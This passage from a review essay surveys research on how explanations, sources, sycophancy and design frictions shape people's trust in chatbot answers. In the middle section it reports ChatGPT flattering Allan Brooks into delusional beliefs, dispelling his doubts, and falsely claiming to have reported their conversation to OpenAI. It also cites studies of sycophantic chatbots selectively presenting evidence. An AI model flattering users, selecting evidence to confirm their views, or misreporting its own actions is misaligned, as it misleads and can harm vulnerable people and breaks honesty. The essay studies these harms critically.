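| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

When nothing was added to the texts, people rated the false ones no lower than the true ones. Zhang and colleagues call this the "fluency trap" because both kinds of text were fluent and people seemed to have no other basis for judging them. One participant said the texts "sound believable and well written".

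This baseline is uncertain. The only true text that people saw without a label or panel was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha, and readers may find quantum computing harder to believe. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest preference for true texts. And since the researchers didn't vary fluency, they can't show that it made the false texts believable. People who know nothing about the history of silk would also have trouble spotting a fictional dynasty in clumsy prose.

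The panel was always right because the researchers set its scores by hand, giving true texts a high score and false ones a score of zero. The large gap therefore shows that people will use a correct verdict if they get one, not that the panel made them better judges of text.

A working version would have to produce the verdict itself. Zhang and colleagues built one that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each. It gives more weight to reputable sites and to results that closely match the claim. It also has the model answer the same question five times and compares all ten pairs of answers. If the answers in three pairs contradict each other, for example, it multiplies the score by 0.7.

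On 200 answers, 41 of them false, this score had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. Web evidence alone did no better than chance (0.47), because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. The contradiction check alone did somewhat better (0.60), but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Suppose that a panel with only two settings had an AUC of 0.535. It would then show "verified" only 7 percentage points more often for true texts than for false ones. If people trusted it as much as they did in the experiment, the gap between their average ratings of true and false texts would be about

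0.07 × 4.15 ≈ 0.3 points

instead of 4.15. They would also give a rating of about 8 to every false text that the panel marked as verified.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

For the three studies that allow the comparison, the table shows how many percentage points each addition raised or lowered people's acceptance of right and wrong answers, compared with showing nothing extra. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used exam problems, Kim and colleagues used trivia questions, and Si and colleagues used claims to fact-check. For the fact-checking claims, people count as accepting an answer if they agreed with the verdict in GPT-3.5's one-sided explanation, whether or not they had seen that explanation.

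| Task | Addition | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | One-sided explanation | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Trivia questions | One-sided explanation | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Fact-checking | One-sided explanation | +26 | +14 |
| Exam problems | Full trace | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Exam problems | Summary of the trace | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | +7.3 | −7.3 |
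| Fact-checking | Explanations for both sides | +12 | −7 |
| Trivia questions | Links to sources | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Fact-checking | Wikipedia passages | +18 | −5 |
| Trivia questions | Explanation and links | +12.7 | −1.3 |
| Fact-checking | Explanation and passages | +26 | +6 |

In all three studies, one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more. The explanations therefore did more than persuade, though some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Opposing arguments and sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but much or all of that reduction disappeared when Kim and colleagues or Si and colleagues added a one-sided explanation to the sources.

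In Zhang and colleagues' study, the panel raised ratings of true texts by 2.3 points and lowered ratings of false texts by about the same amount. This was the most balanced change, but it happened only because the researchers told the panel which texts were true. Fernandes and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot as a whole, which rose by about 0.2 points out of 5 with either kind of trace.

The addition that best helps people reject wrong answers can still leave them with fewer right answers overall. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where Theta was right half the time, people answered more questions correctly with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of the questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. But with both, they would also accept 77% of its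 mistakes instead of 68%, which could matter more if a mistake has serious consequences.

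## Agreement and praise in long conversations

An explanation or a link affects how a user judges an answer. In a conversation, the user's earlier messages also affect which answer she gets. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with and praising the user regardless of the merits, changes which evidence she sees, whereas processing fluency is how easy that evidence is to read.

Suppose a manager suspects that remote work is making her team miss deadlines, and she gives a chatbot her project records. The chatbot could list the four deadlines the team missed while working from home and leave out the five it missed in the office. Every item would be true, but the list would mislead her, and just as much if it were clumsily written. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give a simpler example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Someone who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer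 will probably get an affirming reply, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

Praise can make a language model's reply more welcome, much as flattery makes a personality sketch seem more accurate, but it adds no evidence for the user's theory.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

ChatGPT agreed a great deal with Allan Brooks, the recruiter whose question about pi led to a supposed new framework for mathematics, but gave him almost no evidence for his ideas. The New York Times reported his story in August 2025, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows it almost day by day. On May 6, 2025, Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Within 36 messages, it was comparing his ideas with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

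Brooks's idea was that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics". Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe that it could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and that it had decoded a message from aliens. He told NPR, in the report carried by Michigan Public, that he also believed it had made ChatGPT sentient. He wrote to American and Canadian security agencies to warn them. The conversation lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025).

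He had doubts throughout, but ChatGPT's replies dispelled them. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. A week in, he asked whether they were in a role-play, and it said the discovery was real. After his brother suggested that he was having a manic episode, it wrote him a long explanation of why he wasn't.

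Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on one stretch of more than 200 messages. The tools flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages in that stretch for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% for flattering him as unique.

Two things from outside the conversation ended the delusion. Almost none of the officials and scientists he had contacted replied, which began to weaken his certainty. He also consulted Google's chatbot Gemini. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable. That was probably true, but it was not evidence that the theory was viable. On May 24, he described the case neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance of such a discovery close to zero. He relayed replies between the two chatbots for half an hour, and ChatGPT finally said that none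 of it was real.

That concession was correct, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had become reliable. Once Brooks was angry, ChatGPT agreed that it was dangerous and wrote documents about how it had misled him. It also claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. But some of them would have had these problems without a chatbot.

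### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths tested how selected evidence affects people in a game with a known right answer, adapted from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. They tend to guess something narrow, such as even numbers that go up by two. In this version, the rule was only that all three numbers are even.

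The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw three numbers, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later numbers. If someone guessed "up by two", for example, 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it, though both obey the true rule.

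| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. This difference of 23.6 percentage points (plausible range 13 to 34) is too large to be chance. People who saw fitting examples and people who saw contradicting ones clearly differed in confidence, but the difference in how often they found the rule could be chance.

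A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about the numbers. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the default chatbot. Praise therefore had no obvious harmful effect on whether people found the rule, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

The default chatbot's effect might not come from a tendency to agree, either. A model trained to predict likely text might continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 whatever the player guesses. In the random group, 16% of players dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting examples. If confused players were the most likely to leave, confidence in the random group fell more than the recorded ratings show.

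A short calculation shows why fitting examples are so misleading. Suppose a player gives "even numbers that go up by two" a probability of 60% and "any even numbers" a probability of 40%. Under the narrow rule, every example would go up by two. Under the broad rule, perhaps 5% of random examples would. When she sees 8-10-12, she therefore multiplies her odds on the narrow rule by 1/0.05, or 20:

(60 / 40) × 20 = 30, which is a probability of 97%

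A second such example takes her to 99.8%. This reasoning would be correct if the chatbot had picked its examples at random from those the rule allows. But it picked them to fit her guess, so she would have seen something like 8-10-12 under either rule. She should have stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. They assume that users state each guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and that the chatbot then draws its examples from the stated rule. Under these assumptions, the conversation leaves users' beliefs unchanged on average. Out of 100 players like the one above, 60 would state the narrow rule and 40 the broad one. After enough examples, nearly all of them would be almost certain of the rule they stated, but the split would still be about 60 to 40.

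These imaginary players make only one mistake, which is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. They aren't lazy or looking for flattery. Real players had little at stake in a five-minute number game, so they may have had less reason to question the examples than someone deciding whether to leave a job.

### How a rational user can spiral

In a longer conversation, the user's opinion also changes from one message to the next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model this with a user who wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

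1. The user states an opinion, with a probability equal to her belief in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, even if the claim is false.
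4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood.

Each claim changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more claims for it than against it. Such spirals occurred in less than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot and in half of those with a completely sycophantic one. The rate was half because the sycophantic chatbot reinforces whichever way she leans, and she is as likely to lean the wrong way as the right one. Spirals were significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. A chatbot that made up claims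 at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so false information alone doesn't explain the effect.

Forcing the chatbot to be factual reduces the problem, because it must then choose between two real pieces of evidence. When the user states the falsehood, the chance that at least one of them supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Otherwise both point to the truth, and even a sycophantic chatbot has to report one of them. When she states the truth, both pieces support the falsehood only 0.4², or 16%, of the time. If q is her confidence in the falsehood and every reply is sycophantic but factual, the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

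0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so most conversations move towards the truth. Above about q = 0.71 it is more than half, so the conversation tends to push her further towards the falsehood. Three more misleading facts than helpful ones take her from 50% to 77%, which is past that threshold, so a little bad luck early on can start a spiral towards the falsehood even when every reply is true.

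Warning the user also helped in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. A simulated user who knew how sycophantic replies work, and tried to infer how common they were, spiralled far less often. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot, but moderate sycophancy was harder to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts misled her more than one that invented claims, perhaps because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

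The informed user's remaining risk is small. If she correctly understands how the chatbot works, she should be wrong only about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure, so she would spiral in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The high rates occur for the naive user, who calculates probabilities perfectly but misunderstands how the chatbot works. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter when chatbots have so many users, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

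The model leaves out two things that mattered to Brooks. The simulated user has no source except the chatbot, but a second chatbot and silence from experts helped Brooks stop believing the theory. The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just expressed, including doubt. When Brooks wondered whether it was all role-play, such a chatbot would have offered him evidence that it was, but ChatGPT defended the theory.

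### Agreement with the user or with itself?

ChatGPT's defence of the theory is easier to explain if a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in chat logs donated by nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs contained 390,447 messages. Many of the donors came from the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to run.

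A language model marked each message in which a user or chatbot endorsed a delusion, defined as an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It marked 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'. The researchers then estimated how much each marked message raised the odds of another one later, and how quickly the influence faded. A half-life of two turns means that half the influence is gone after that speaker's next two messages.

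| Influence | Half-life | Typical increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 turns | 3.0 times |
| User on herself | 2.4 turns | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | 1.5 times |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | 1.3 times |

Mehta and colleagues found that a delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages had more influence on what it wrote. The researchers conclude that users tend to set off sudden increases in delusional content, which chatbots then sustain.

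This is plausible because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. After fifty replies that treat chronoarithmics as a real discovery, another is likely. This also fits the finding that models are more confident in answers attributed to them.

But the comparison somewhat understates the effect of agreement with the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, so they had more messages whose influence could accumulate. Sycophancy may also start the problem, when a chatbot endorses an idea because the user likes it, and consistency with that endorsement may then prolong it.

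The study also can't establish causes. If two people spend an hour discussing a shared delusion, each message will predict the next simply because the topic hasn't changed. The model that marked each message was also given the three before it, which could make neighbouring messages look more alike than they were. All 19 donors had been through severe episodes, and most of those whose chatbot is known used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of Brooks's conversation. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment on such episodes would be unethical.

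If they are right, a chatbot must be able to abandon a claim it has already endorsed, and training it to disagree more with its users is not enough. Safety tests that examine only its first reply to a delusional message will not measure this ability.

### Certainty, trust and decisions in experiments

Experiments on milder forms of sycophancy find effects on people's certainty more consistently than on their decisions. Batista and Griffiths describe research in which Rathje and colleagues found that brief political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that research.

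*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one. The experiment compared the sycophantic model with one instructed to do the opposite, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

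*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini chatbot with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answers, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

In their first study, 200 people each used one of these versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The versions did not clearly differ in how often people changed their minds, but people were more likely to lose some confidence after talking to the objective version than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study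 could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. It is also unclear whether losing confidence was an improvement, because these questions have no agreed answers.

The best evidence against the fear of spirals comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. People first indicated which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without talking to a chatbot.

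The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without a chat. It also slightly improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

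Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not leave people further apart than having no chat. People also found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was more sycophantic. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that users dislike getting less agreement than they are used to but do not necessarily want more.

These results can be reconciled with the number game, where players had no evidence except the chatbot's examples, and the fitting examples never contradicted their guesses. In the decision experiment, more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some bias and correct for it. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than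 those who used it less.

Sycophancy therefore seems most dangerous when it removes almost all contrary evidence and the user can't easily find any elsewhere. Both conditions are often met when a user works out a theory alone with a chatbot, but usually not when a user is choosing how much to invest. However, the conversations in this experiment lasted only about three minutes, too short for a user and a chatbot to build much on each other's claims.

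### Memory, personalisation and length

Shortly before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to remember details from earlier conversations. Milton suggests that this helped ChatGPT learn to tell Brooks what he wanted to hear. That may be true, but one case can't show how much memory contributed. In the same month as the memory change, OpenAI also released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then withdrew it about a week before the conversation began.

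*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that giving models a stored profile of the user often made them more agreeable. But a profile did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, and the user's past conversations did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic. Models also mirrored a user's political views more when the context revealed more about the user.

Such histories reflect both who the user is and what the conversation has been like. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two by giving models invented user profiles, only some of which match the rest of the conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three ways memory can go wrong. A model may accept a false fact that suits the user's profile, confirm a memory it never stored, or endorse an exaggerated version of the user's values. The second could be particularly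 harmful in a long project, because if a user asks whether an earlier test succeeded, the model might confidently say yes even though the test never happened.

There is less evidence about what memory does to users. In their five-day experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that several changes in how people related to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Researchers who compare users before and after they get a chatbot with memory could therefore mistake the effect of repeated use for the effect of memory.

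The effect of length is still harder to isolate. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long conversations, and Adler recommends that chatbots encourage users to start new ones. But someone who is already becoming obsessed with an idea will write more messages, so a link between length and delusion doesn't show that length caused it.

The model matters too. *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, from 404 Media, reports a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. Gemini had helped Brooks, but he had asked it neutral questions in a new conversation.

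The number game had three rounds, the policy discussions had at most seven exchanges, and Akbulut and colleagues followed people for five days. All of these were much shorter than Brooks's 300 hours. Researchers could study part of the problem safely by replaying real conversations to a model and asking it the same neutral question after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages. This would show whether the model's answers get worse as conversations get longer, but not how much a real user would believe the model.

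## Asking users to explain or answer first

Psychologists expose the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to write an explanation, and some designers now build the same task into chatbots. A user who has to explain an answer finds out how much of it she can explain, instead of judging her understanding by how easy the answer felt.

Explaining an answer after reading it tests whether the user understood it, but not whether it is true. To judge whether it is true, she might do better to answer the question herself before she sees the model's answer, so that she has an independent opinion to compare with it.

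### Explaining the answer back

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a system called Deep3 with 85 people, most of them students at European universities. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three modified versions:

- The "future-self explanations" version gave a short answer, asked the student to explain it in her own words, and corrected her explanation. Students interviewed beforehand had wanted something like talking to a better-informed version of themselves.
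- The contrastive version added counterarguments and common misconceptions, with optional questions about them.
- The guided version gave hints about the next step and held back the solution until the student had made an attempt.

Every participant spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

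Students with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but had the lowest average grades on both tasks, 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. The table shows how much higher the other groups' grades were, in standard deviations:

| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Future-self explanations | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive | 0.32 | 0.74 |
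| Guided hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

With only about 21 people per group, just one of these six differences, the gain from guided hints on the puzzle, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Students who explained the concept back gave ratings of their own understanding that were closest to their test scores. They rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36 out of 3. Converted to percentages, ratings exceeded scores by 28 points with the ordinary chatbot (91% against 63%) and by 4 points with future-self explanations (83% against 79%). About two thirds of this narrowing came from higher scores and the rest from lower ratings. The conversion is crude because nobody told the students that a rating of 4 should mean a score of 75%. Similar group averages also don't show that the students who understood least rated themselves lowest.

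The modified versions also gave shorter answers than the ordinary chatbot and offered quizzes and summaries, any of which might have helped. Students may also have learned more because they spent longer on the tasks. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the students who explained the concept back finished faster than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the sign of the statistic in their results table suggests that these students took longer.

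The students didn't find the modified versions significantly more work, but they could skip much of the extra thinking. Students using the contrastive version answered less than a third of the quizzes it offered, and some using the future-self version didn't realise that they were the ones being asked for an explanation.

### Lower confidence, same plans

Even if explaining makes people less confident, they may not act differently. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students how well they understood how ChatGPT works and how likely they were to submit its text in an assignment. Eighty of them then tried to explain step by step how it produces its answers. The other 90 read a university's warning against using it, which covered fraud, unreliable sources and the risk of getting caught. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

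Explaining how ChatGPT works lowered students' ratings of their understanding, as explaining does with zippers. The warning raised the ratings, although it didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Students may have felt that they ought to understand more after reading it, or they may have counted any new fact about ChatGPT as understanding. It's plausible that they counted any new fact, because about 36% of the explanations in the other group only described what ChatGPT does or how to use it.

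Neither task changed how likely students said they were to submit ChatGPT's text. Their average answer was already low, at 2.9 out of 7, so it had little room to fall. It also isn't obvious that it should have fallen, because a student who realises she can't explain how a language model works learns nothing about whether its text will get her a good grade. A fairer test would ask people to explain a theory a chatbot had given them and then measure whether they became less willing to act on it.

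### Answering before the model does

The best-known experiment on making people think before they accept an AI's advice predates ChatGPT. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

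Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, and found no significant differences among them, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
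| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, although they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It didn't make them more accurate overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. If q is the share of the AI's suggestions that are right, expected accuracy is

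suggestion at once: 0.72q + 0.08(1 − q)

cognitive forcing: 0.67q + 0.27(1 − q)

If the AI is right about 79% of the time, people would find the right ingredient equally often whether they saw its suggestion at once or went through cognitive forcing. If it is right 95% of the time, they would find it 69% of the time when shown the suggestion at once and 65% of the time with cognitive forcing. The break-even point is approximate because it depends on a rough estimate that cognitive forcing lowers success by 5 points when the advice is good.

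A user who answers first still has to decide what to do when the model disagrees with her. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is right 55% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the shared answer is right 79% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right 71% of the time. Disagreement is a good reason to check, but if she can't check, she should usually accept the model's answer.

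People who answer first and then consult a model don't always do better than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered first and then consulted a model that was right 75% of the time. Their final answers were right 71% of the time.

Later research on cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on these judgments, particularly among people low in need for cognition (how much someone enjoys demanding thought). In the experiment with meals, by contrast, people with low and high need for cognition both became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only those with high need for cognition became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best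 replacement.

### How much time the user has

Answering first also takes time that people may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents of varying reliability about chemical contamination in a town and write an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, throughout, for the last third or not at all. The scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments the essays contained:

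| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. When they had 30 minutes, those who started alone did better. The reversal is well supported, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was significant on its own.

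People who got the chatbot late did no better in 30 minutes than people who never had it, so any advantage over the other two groups came from working alone, not from using the chatbot afterwards. The late group's essays were less one-sided than those of people without a chatbot, though, so the chatbot may have helped in that way. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Yet the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so Zhi and colleagues found no sign that people noticed the chatbot had made them do worse.

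### Questions in place of statements

A chatbot can also make users think by asking them questions instead of giving them answers. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helped 204 people spot bad logic in statements on divisive social issues. People who got questions from an AI system recognised flawed statements better than those who got explanations, even though the system giving explanations was always right. But a system can ask a useful question about a flaw only if it has identified the flaw. A chatbot that fails to detect its own mistake may ask only about things that don't matter.

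Generic questions avoid this problem, but there is less evidence that they work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues showed 214 people an AI system's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake. Some people had to identify what a step in the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a crucial step changed or failed, some did both and some did neither.

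People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, but the difference was significant only compared with people who considered changes to the plan. Neither group clearly did better than people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than getting no questions. These results conflict too much to recommend either kind of question.

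Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six ways of making a chatbot harder to use. Their 24 participants wrote short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot and with each of the six versions, and later tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.88 for paragraphs written alone, 0.38 for those written with the ordinary chatbot, and about 0.78 for those written with a chatbot that replied only with questions. Asking users for a draft answer before the chatbot replied didn't clearly improve recall over the ordinary chatbot.

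This measures memory for one's own text, not understanding of an explanation. People who got only questions had to write the paragraph themselves, so it isn't surprising that they remembered it. But the comparison suggests that a first attempt may do little for memory if the chatbot then supplies a finished text.

### Effort, dislike and ways around it

People took longer to finish the task with each of Chen and Gero's six versions than when they wrote without a chatbot. They needed about six minutes with the questioning version, compared with about three with the ordinary chatbot. They found all six versions more frustrating than the ordinary one. One version hid the reply again after 15 seconds, and a participant thought its only use would be to frustrate people. During development, Chen and Gero also tried shaking text and random capital letters, which are more extreme than a hard-to-read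 font, but dropped them because people could hardly use the replies.

Users' dislike of having to explain or answer first may be hard to avoid. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the features that best protect users from mistakes.

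People can also meet a requirement without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. One of Chen and Gero's versions accepted only messages of at least 20 words and limited its replies to about half the length of the message. One participant padded his requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the model had written earlier. A user who has to explain an answer could ask a second chatbot to write the explanation. The Deep3 experiment couldn't show how often this would happen, because the students shared their screens with a researcher throughout. Asking for a spoken explanation would make cheating less convenient, though a user could still read the chatbot's explanation aloud.

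Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how much people lose when they get answers immediately, and the evidence conflicts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 available. After the researchers removed it without warning, the people who had used it did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily than those who hadn't. But in *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had learned with ordinary AI help got 62% of the final questions right, compared with 65% for those without AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

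Some users explain their thinking without being asked. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who more often voiced their own reasoning to an assistant during a game later played better without it. This held after the researchers controlled for earlier skill and how often people had used the assistant. The result is still a correlation, though, and people who like to reason aloud may learn more anyway.

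A chatbot could also respond to what the user probably thinks without making her write it down. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an AI system predicted what a person would choose and explained how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved later decisions made without AI more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, and didn't make decisions with AI less accurate. Because the user doesn't have to write an explanation, she can't have another chatbot write it for her, but she also never finds out whether she could have produced it herself.

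## How people judge research ideas and theories written with models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers and could count how often people accepted wrong ones. A new theory or research idea can't be checked against known answers, so even experts have to judge it largely from the text until someone tests it, proves it or finds its flaw.

### Research ideas before and after a trial

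In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared human and AI ideas for new ways to prompt language models. They paid 49 specialists in language processing to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded the duplicates and ranked the rest. Another model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

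In one study, reviewers who didn't know whether research ideas came from people or a model rated the novelty of the AI ideas at 5.64 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.84. Smoother prose is unlikely to explain the difference, since a model had rewritten both sets of proposals. But the AI proposals were longer (1,186 words on average, against 902), and the human writers may not have offered their best work. Most thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

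The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

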